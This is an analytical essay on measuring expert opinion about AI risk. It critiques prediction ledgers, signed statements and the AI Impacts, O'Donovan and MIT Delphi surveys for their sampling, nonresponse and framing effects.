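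One in five is a poor record, but it is weak evidence about experts in general. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 1% and 72% (a 95% confidence interval). They are also far from random, since bold predictions get more attention than cautious ones and are probably less likely to come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this problem because each edition ends with about ten predictions and the next edition grades all of them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The report grades its own predictions, which is a weakness, but readers would notice if it left out an embarrassing one.

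The Hinton entry shows how much a verdict depends on the wording of the test. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. His claim was about performance, but the operators tested a claim about jobs, which was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. They marked the prediction as missed because the number of American radiologists had grown by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. A hospital might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. The operators also created the entry in June 2026, five years after the target date, so they already knew the answer when they wrote the test. By September the figure displayed beside the verdict was a projection of radiologist numbers up to 2055, which can't show what had happened by 2021.

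Archiving addresses some of the faults of ordinary lists. If an editor swaps an old remark for a new one, or turns "more than 10%" into "roughly 10%", readers can compare the entry with the original. This helps less when the source is second-hand, as with Hinton, whose 2016 words come from a 2022 article. Archiving also doesn't affect who speaks in public or whom the operators choose. The AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts on 15 August. One that was still pending, "Agents earn revenue", was missing from the list three weeks later. Readers who see only the remaining entries can't detect a removal like this from those entries' histories.

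None of the 11 forecasts is a p(doom). Nobody could grade a p(doom) as a hit, because no one would survive the catastrophe to do so, and a person who gave 10% is not wrong if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The site also runs an ungraded news feed, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), with quotations and archived copies. On 20 November it included an OpenAI board member's warning that an AI takeover of society could be months away. Many other items link to one of the numbered forecasts, but none of the forecasts matches this warning.

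### What a signature shows

A signed statement avoids the problem of paraphrase because everyone endorses the same words. The best-known example is the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence letter from May 2023 that lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree to it. Hundreds signed, including Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, Altman of OpenAI, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

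The drawback of that breadth, as Altman's case showed, is that people with very different estimates can all sign. Critics also suspected company leaders of signing for publicity or to shape regulation in their favour, and readers can't rule that out from a signature alone.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is longer and more specific. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, warn of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

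Seventy-six of them added comments, which show that people with different beliefs can sign the same statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about governance and the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic saw an American-backed effort as vital to "the liberties of the free world". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. An analyst who coded all four as "worried about extinction" would be guessing about at least three of them.

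How many AI company employees share the view is harder to say. The count is the product of four numbers:

*signatures = people eligible × share who heard of it × share of those who agree × share of those who sign*

Suppose that 4,000 people were eligible to sign, 90% heard about the statement, 65% of those agreed with it and half of those who agreed signed. That gives 1,170 signatures. A population of 39,000 would produce the same number if 30% heard about the statement, 20% of those agreed and half of those who agreed signed. The count alone therefore can't show whether most people who knew about the statement agreed with it. It does show that over a thousand people, some of them very senior, were willing to endorse the text, which is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI.

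Even the eligible population is unclear. On 28 July the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which then had 1,134 signatures. Most signatories were technical staff, but they also included a recruiter, an account executive, a content producer, and people in Google's cloud business and Meta's virtual-reality division. If every employee of Google and Meta could sign, the denominator is enormous. It is much smaller if we count only people who build AI models, but we would then have to exclude some of the signatures as well.

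This also makes it hard to compare companies. Anthropic had 533 signatures, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's staff may well be more concerned than Google's, but word may also have spread faster at Anthropic, and signing is easier when your chief executive has signed.

Of the 1,134 signatures, 867 were named and 267 anonymous. Anonymity can bring in people who fear for their jobs or dislike publicity, but outsiders have to trust the organisers to have checked that each anonymous signature belongs to a real employee who signed only once. Without the anonymous option, the count that day would have been between 867 and 1,134, depending on how many of the 267 would have given their names. Allowing anonymity could therefore have raised the total by as much as 31% with no difference in anyone's beliefs.

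Readers can also compare named signatures, unlike anonymous ones, with what the same people say at other times. Coxon, Hubinger and Wolfe, who all spoke out in September 2026, were already on the list on 28 July. Coxon had therefore expressed concern publicly before his resignation post, though his signature doesn't show when the concern began or how high he thought the risk was.

The increase from hundreds of signatories in 2023 to more than a thousand in 2026 doesn't show that concern grew, because the two statements call for different things. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but distrusts the US government might sign only the first, while a colleague who finds talk of extinction silly but fears that society can't adapt fast enough might sign only the second. The statements also went to different groups: academics, executives and public figures in 2023, and company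 employees in 2026.

Repeating the same text would not be enough to measure a change in support either, because signatures accumulate and the total normally rises even if support is falling. *Pacing the Frontier* gained 37 signatures between akrolsmir's copy and the count of 1,171, most likely because more people had heard of it. To measure a change, the organisers would have to ask the same people to sign the same sentence again and record who now declined.

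### Rules for a compilation that could track change

A compilation of public remarks could do much better than the existing ones if its editors followed six rules.

1. Choose the people first, by a rule that ignores their views. One option is everyone who held a senior research post at certain AI companies on a given day, plus a random draw of authors from the main machine learning conferences. Keep them on the list if they change jobs or stop talking about risk.
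2. Give every remark its own row, with the date, the exact words, the question that prompted them and an archived copy. A new remark never replaces an old one, and a retraction gets a row too.
3. Code the outcome, the cause, the deadline and any condition separately, and leave a field blank if the speaker left it open. Note whether a deadline is fixed, like 2100, or moves forward each year, like "within a decade".
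4. Have two people code each remark independently, then publish the data, the conversion rules and their disagreements. AI Futures' *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which traces two forecasters' AGI dates from 2018 to 2026, explains for example that it plots a bare "2030" as 2030.5.
5. Search for every person at regular intervals and record silence. Someone who said nothing is different from someone who refused to give a number, and both differ from someone whose remarks the editors failed to find. AI Futures marks the years 2013 to 2017 as "Unknown" for one of its two forecasters, because no numerical prediction of his from that time has turned up.
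6. Report a change of view only where the same person has given two figures for the same outcome on comparable terms, and print the number of such pairs beside every trend. If only eight people out of 100 have given two comparable figures, readers should know that the trend rests on eight.

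## The repeated AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Lists, ledgers and petitions include only people who chose to speak. Survey organisers first choose whom to contact, then ask them all the same questions and can count how many don't respond. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers this way in four rounds, all led by Katja Grace, and has published the results of three.

### The rounds and who answered

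| Round | People invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Every author from the previous year at six venues whose address the team could find | 2,778 | 15% |

Results from the 2023 round first appeared in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal version, published under the same title by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), also covers the 2022 round and adds comparisons with 2016. The questions hardly changed between rounds, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the third round a rerun of the first two.

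Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which dates from after the journal version came out that October, still lists them as "coming soon". The 2023 round therefore appears to be the latest with published results. Its respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so their answers are a poor guide to what the field thinks in 2026.

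Publishing at one of these venues is a low bar for expertise on AI risk, and many authors are early in their careers. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. But seniority made little difference to respondents' answers about risk.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team shows each respondent a random subset of the questions. In 2023 each person judged four of 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, which gave about 250 answers per task. Some readers have mistaken the low answer counts for mass refusal. For example, only 149 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the best-known extinction question, because the software showed it to only some of them. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 90% answered even the most skipped question. Because the questions are assigned at random,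 the smaller groups represent all respondents without bias, though with a larger sampling error.

### The risk answers

Grace's team asks about catastrophe in two ways. In one question, all respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also gets one of several questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

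| Event | 2022: median, mean | 2023: median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad outcome | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% |

None of the medians changed between 2022 and 2023, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016. However, the 2022 groups were too small to establish that opinion was stable. On the question about future AI advances, the mean rose by half a percentage point. With 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, so the mean could have risen by a quarter of its value without the survey detecting it.

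Medians are also slow to reflect change when people answer in round numbers. According to AI Impacts, 5% is both the 45th percentile and the median answer. Many respondents could have moved from 1% to 4%, or from 10% to 30%, without changing the median.

On the question about HLMI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A five-point fall in the mean is too large to be due to chance in samples of 559 and 2,704. Some of it may be due to differences in who finished the questionnaire. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, and the 559 answers came from about three quarters of the 2022 respondents. But even if all the missing people had been asked and had answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, so this can't explain the whole fall.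 The mean on the question about future AI advances did not fall, so whether concern seems to have fallen or held steady in 2023 depends on which question a writer cites.

The wording with a median of 10% covers extinction caused by human inability to control AI. This is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Respondents nevertheless gave the narrower event a mean of 19.4% and the broader one 16.2%. The team assigned the wordings at random, and a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 answers differ in the same direction. Mentioning a specific route to disaster probably makes disaster easier to imagine. The difference in wording shifted the mean six times as much as the year from 2022 to 2023 did.

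Another team's result also casts some doubt on the steady 5%. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at the same two conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 they invited took part. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, as Grace and colleagues note. That three-point gap is larger than the change in any of the AI Impacts medians over seven years. Opinion may have dipped and recovered between 2016 and 2022, or small differences between the surveys may explain the gap.

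The median estimate of the probability of the worst outcome stayed the same over this period, but other attitudes changed a good deal. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% to 10%.

Another objection is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller, as the public's much lower answers when asked for odds suggest. Grace replies that someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5. That seems right about rounding, but some people may still use 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it".

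### The jump in timelines

In 2022, the respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. A little over a year later, the same respondents' combined forecast put that date at 2047.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and average all the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, so 2047 is not the date that the typical respondent named. The method is also sensitive to small decisions. The team first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The one-year difference between the 2016 forecast (2061) and the 2022 forecast is therefore no larger than the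 effect of those changes.

The expected dates for nearer milestones changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected date came forward by one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. The smaller change is partly because most of these tasks were less than ten years away and had little room to move. But respondents still seem to have changed their minds more about HLMI than about the steps towards it, since HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, a cut of about a third, and the tasks show no similar cut.

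The forecast arrival of HLMI moved 13 years earlier while the risk answers stayed the same. These results are compatible because the main extinction question has no deadline. As with Christiano's warning, an earlier arrival should raise the risk within a fixed period but need not raise the risk over all time. The team introduced its 100-year wording only in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and a century is too long for the answers to be very sensitive to a 13-year shift. Answers about the next ten or twenty years might have changed sharply.

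### What the framing tests reveal

The team built two tests of framing effects into the timeline questions. One randomly splits respondents into two halves. The fixed-probabilities half is given a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and estimates how many years it will take for the milestone to be that likely to be feasible. The fixed-years half is given a number of years (usually 10, 20 or 50) and estimates the probability that the milestone will be feasible by then. For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which the team has kept so that the rounds remain comparable.

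Both halves of the respondents are describing the same kind of curve, so their answers should agree. But in 2023 the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040, and the fixed-years half put it at 2057. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which framing is closer to what respondents believe, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

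The other test compares HLMI with "full automation of labor". The survey defines labor as fully automated when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, the definition concerns feasibility, not adoption. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together.

| 50% chance by | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
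|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labor question comes after several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and after a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may lead respondents to give later dates. Some may also be predicting when employers will replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore that.

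Gaps like these make the number in any single forecast nearly meaningless. In 2024, a newspaper could have cited the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to match humans in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

Shifts between rounds are more trustworthy, provided that the mix of framings stays the same. If the fixed-years framing adds 17 years in both rounds and half the respondents get it each time, the distortion cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other. But raising the fixed-probabilities share from a half to three quarters would make the combined date roughly four years earlier even if no one's opinion changed. Switching completely from fixed years to fixed probabilities would make it 17 years earlier, which is more than the entire shift between 2022 and 2023.

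By this standard, the 2023 shift is well supported. The team kept the mix constant and also tested the change among fixed-probabilities respondents alone, where it was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for full automation). In 2023, even the framing with the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. The forecast for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, compared with 13 for HLMI, but both shifts shortened the remaining time by almost the same proportion, about a third.

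The direction of the change from 2016 to 2022 also depends on the question. The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. The surveys are best read as showing no clear shift in those six years.

*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that anyone can use to run their own analysis of the 2023 data. This is useful because deciding how to combine the answers, like choosing a framing, is a judgement call.

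### From two venues to six

In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to its existing venues, NeurIPS and ICML. This brought in researchers from a wider range of AI specialties and gave the survey nearly four times as many respondents. It also meant that differences between the 2022 and 2023 results could be due to the change in who was surveyed.

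Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents from other venues explained the drop from 2060 to 2047 by looking separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. If this group had still expected HLMI in 2060, then by rough arithmetic the other 42% would have had to expect it around 2029 to bring the average down to 2047. A 31-year difference between the groups would have been obvious in the comparison.

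This check accounts for the new venues but not for turnover at the old ones. The 2022 invitations went to people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 invitations to people who had published in 2022. AI was booming, and newcomers to NeurIPS may have held different views from the researchers already publishing there. The published comparisons don't track the same respondents from one survey to the next, so they can't rule this out. But the shift was large and the interval short, so the most likely explanation by far is still that researchers changed their minds.

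### The 85% who did not answer

Nonresponse is the most serious weakness of these surveys. Suppose that 15% of the people invited respond, and 40% of them hold some opinion. Respondents who hold it then make up 6% of all invitees. If none of the others share it, the true figure is 6%. If all of them do, it is 6% plus the 85% who stayed silent, or 91%. In general, with a response rate *r* and a share *s* among respondents, the share *S* among everyone invited must satisfy

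*rs ≤ S ≤ rs + (1 − r)*

The usual margin of error for 2,778 answers is about two points in either direction, but it covers only random sampling error. The range from 6% to 91% allows for whatever the majority who didn't respond might think, and a bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. Even a 50% response rate would leave a range from 20% to 70%.

The extremes of such a range are implausible. A realistic estimate depends on how much more or less likely people with the opinion were to respond than everyone else. A 40% share among respondents means 25% among all invitees if they were twice as likely to respond, and 57% if they were half as likely.

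The organisers tried to keep this ratio close to one by saying little about the subject. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention extinction or risk. It promised anonymity and $50, or an equivalent donation to charity. The team offered the payment to everyone because it had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot group. Payment helps because it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject. Invitees could still have guessed more from the organisers' names or from links to earlier rounds.

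Few people left after seeing the questions. Around 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject were driving away many sceptics, we would expect more of them to leave when they reached it.

For the 2023 survey, the team also looked up background details for many people who had not responded. Most groups had responded at similar rates, with two exceptions. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would make the survey's risk estimates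 too low.

To check whether people promoting a cause skewed the results, Grace relies most on the answers of researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These researchers are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the topic a particular interest. That group would include nearly all the AI safety researchers, and removing it entirely would leave the median at about 5%.

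These results make it hard to believe that worried activists produced the 5% figure. They are much weaker evidence about people who skipped the survey because they thought the subject was silly. Many of those people have given it little thought, so they are missing from the group the check uses as its benchmark.

### Dietterich's refusal and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because many of the questions seemed to be written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. The criticism became public after headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the survey might have been "biased toward an alarmist perspective".

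This is partly right. The question that every respondent answers starts from the assumption that HLMI will exist, so someone who thinks HLMI is a fantasy can't say so there. The question also gives human extinction as the example of a bad outcome. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have a long-standing interest in existential risk.

Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. Half of the respondents got questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, which someone who wanted a biased sample would have little reason to do. Some critics complain that experts have no technical basis for such forecasts. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway.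 The survey answers also disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. About a thousand respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and that is a lower bound on the number of researchers who are worried.

The 5% figure depends less on whether the questions are slanted than on how many people acted as Dietterich did. Grace knows of a few cases and estimates from a tiny informal poll that they make up something like 10% of non-respondents, but doubts that the share is really that high. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If a tenth of the non-respondents were objectors who would all have given less than 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share for all invitees would be 53%. The median would still be at least 5%, which supports Grace's conclusion that the effect is small.

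But the median would fall below 5% if the objectors made up more than 16% of non-respondents. In the 2024 round, the team gave people who declined a link through which they could explain why. Twelve did so, out of tens of thousands, and two of the twelve (17%) said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One of their worries was that long-term risks get attention at the expense of present ones. Twelve volunteers are too few to establish whether the true share is above 16%. For the median to fall to zero, objectors who would have answered 0% would have to make up at least a quarter of non-respondents, which is much less plausible. So "a few percent" is a safer summary of the typical researcher's answer than "5%".

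To learn more about nonresponse bias, Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50. If the organisers chose those people at random and the higher payment doubled their response rate, the extra respondents would be people who normally refuse. If their answers were similar to those of other respondents, that would be good evidence that the bias is small.

Grace also concedes that it is unclear what respondents had in mind when they answered. Several mentioned outcomes other than extinction in comments, and an open question might bring out more of these.

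### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Sandle concluded that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

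The closest earlier figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts round. When Grace's team asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower". Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 39% wanted faster progress. Combined support for slower progress was therefore 35%, compared with more than half three years later, but the two figures may not be directly comparable.

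Such a rise is quite possible. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for tools to control its pace. But the 2023 question had no option to stop, and it was about what would make respondents optimistic, not what they favoured. Respondents also had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes a common reason for opposing a slowdown, the fear that rivals would carry on.

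Nonresponse alone could produce the same increase. If 35% of researchers still wanted slower progress in 2026, but a year of alarming news had made them twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about it, they would make up 52% of the respondents. Sandle's figure is second-hand, and it deserves little weight as evidence of a trend until readers can check it against the questionnaire, the invitation list and the response rate.

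## Two large expert surveys published in 2026

Grace's team asked AI researchers how likely extinction or disempowerment is, and the median answer was 5%. Two other teams published large surveys in 2026 whose headline figures look very different, mostly because of the questions and the choice of experts. In one, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, which seems to show less concern than the 5% median. In the other, experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which seems to show more.

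### An open question to 4,260 researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, listed everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of an online research repository between January 2020 and February 2024, which gave 165,226 names. They emailed a random sample of 99,516, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

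The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% (4,260 people) were included in the analysis, so nonresponse could distort the results even more than in Grace's surveys. Three quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

The answers were also 20 months old when the paper came out. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, which covered an earlier release of the results, notes that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In the survey, 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. Those answers were more than two years old when Sandle reported majority support for slowing or stopping frontier development.

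The 3% figure comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, slightly less than privacy and slightly more than the overuse of AI. Respondents also named worries that few survey designers would have listed, including hype (5.1%) and the possibility that progress might stall (1.0%).

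The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk but put "Eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, with 1.0%, although Grace's question combines the two. Another 4.0% named alignment and control. Together the three make up at most 8.4%, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories and not everyone who mentions alignment is thinking of a catastrophe. One respondent in the alignment category was worried about making "increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that might not share our interests. Under any of these definitions, people whose main worry is losing control of AI are a small minority.

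### Unprompted worries and prompted probabilities

The 3% is a share of people, while Grace's 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. Suppose that 100 researchers all put extinction at 5% and mass unemployment at 60%, and all worry more about unemployment. None would name extinction as their main worry, but their median probability for it would be 5%. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% may still fear it most.

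An open question that asks for only one worry misses many of the concerns people hold. In another part of O'Donovan's questionnaire, respondents ticked possible harms on a list. According to Tech Brew, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, almost nine times the share who named misinformation as their one worry. Similarly, 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, but only 4.0% named privacy. Most people who hold a concern will therefore not mention it when they can name only one, and the same is presumably true of existential risk. In Grace's 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If one in eleven of them considered it their biggest worry, about 3.4% of all respondents would name it in answer to an open question.

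O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk, which is a fair reason to ask an open question as well. Their results are good evidence that extinction does not dominate AI researchers' concerns, whatever impression the news may give. But they also advise policymakers and researchers to work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks", and the 3% gives that advice little support, because people may rarely worry about a risk, such as a house fire, and still want protection against it.

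People's answers varied with their beliefs about AGI. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. In the first group 2% wrote about hype, compared with 10% in the second.

An open-ended question is a poor way to track changes in p(doom), because the news affects which risks respondents think to mention. If the team had asked again in the week after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, many more researchers would probably have named extinction, including some whose estimate of its probability had not changed.

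### A hundred points for each risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a more specialised group a much more detailed question. The team, from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, holding one round a month from September to November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantial research contributions, and nearly all had the two years of work. Some were invited, some were recommended by colleagues, and others volunteered through a public form.

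The team divided AI risk into 24 categories, and each expert rated only those they knew about. As a result, the number of qualified experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was to occur by 2030. MIT FutureTech has published the definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten give an idea of the scale:

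| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
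| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. This rule can raise the estimated chance of catastrophe considerably. Suppose a risk has an independent 1% chance of being catastrophic in each of the ten ways. The chance that it is catastrophic in at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

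The threshold for "catastrophic" here, a million deaths, is also much lower than in most discussions of p(doom). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks about the deaths of 10% of the world's population, which is about 800 times as many people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with the higher threshold produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

The financial threshold, $100 billion, is lower still. The team had planned to set it at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panel member asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Others thought AI had already passed the new threshold. Two of them put cyberattacks and scams above a "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year, apparently after dividing $100 billion by the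 five years of the forecast. Another pointed out that losses would reach $100 billion if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for one year, which the expert thought could happen even in a future that goes well.

### What the experts answered

Under "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risk, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, averaged 21.5% and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. Power centralisation followed at 18.0%, competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other) at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%. The chart that Scribner reprinted in September 2026 shows the same figures for dangerous capabilities and false information. The 95% confidence interval for false information is 8.9% to 18.1%, so a new sample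 of similar experts might well have put it below 10%.

These figures are means, and a few very worried people can raise a mean a lot. If a fifth of the experts answered 50% and everyone else 3%, the mean would be 12.4% and the median 3%. Saeri and colleagues report that panel members differed sharply over how many points to give catastrophe. A journalist who compares the Delphi study's means with Grace's median will therefore exaggerate the difference.

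The label on MIT's interactive page, *AI Priority Risk View*, is also misleading. It describes the numbers as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but each expert divided points among all five levels rather than choosing one. The 21.5% could come from a panel in which every expert gave Catastrophic 21.5 points.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the figures for the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if each risk had a 10% chance of causing one, but only if the risks were independent. A pandemic created with the help of AI could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics or governance failure. The last two are more causes of disasters than kinds of disaster, and one expert gave governance failure 40 points for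 catastrophe because it leads to other harms.

The experts also estimated the risks under a second scenario, in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The estimates for all 24 risks fell. Dangerous capabilities dropped by about 10 percentage points to 12%, weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points to 12%, and competitive dynamics by 10 points to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

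It is hard to say how much of that drop reflects confidence in particular policies. The team deliberately kept the description short, so one expert may have imagined safety tests and another an international treaty. People who answer for "no new measures" and then for "sensible measures" also know that the second number should be lower. One panel member noticed that they tended to move their answers by about five points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of this was "cognitive bias" towards round numbers. The average severity of each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.36 to 0.53. The reductions were similar for problems as different as toxic content and bioweapons, which suggests that some experts lowered all their ratings by roughly the same amount.

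### What changed between rounds

Some experts revised their answers between rounds. One raised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading comments that traced severe accidents to companies cutting corners on safety. Others wrote that they stood by their earlier estimates.

Saeri and colleagues report the final distributions for severity but not the averages by round, so readers can't tell whether the discussion made the panel more or less worried. The discussion did not produce agreement about catastrophe. The team describes this as disagreement that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves".

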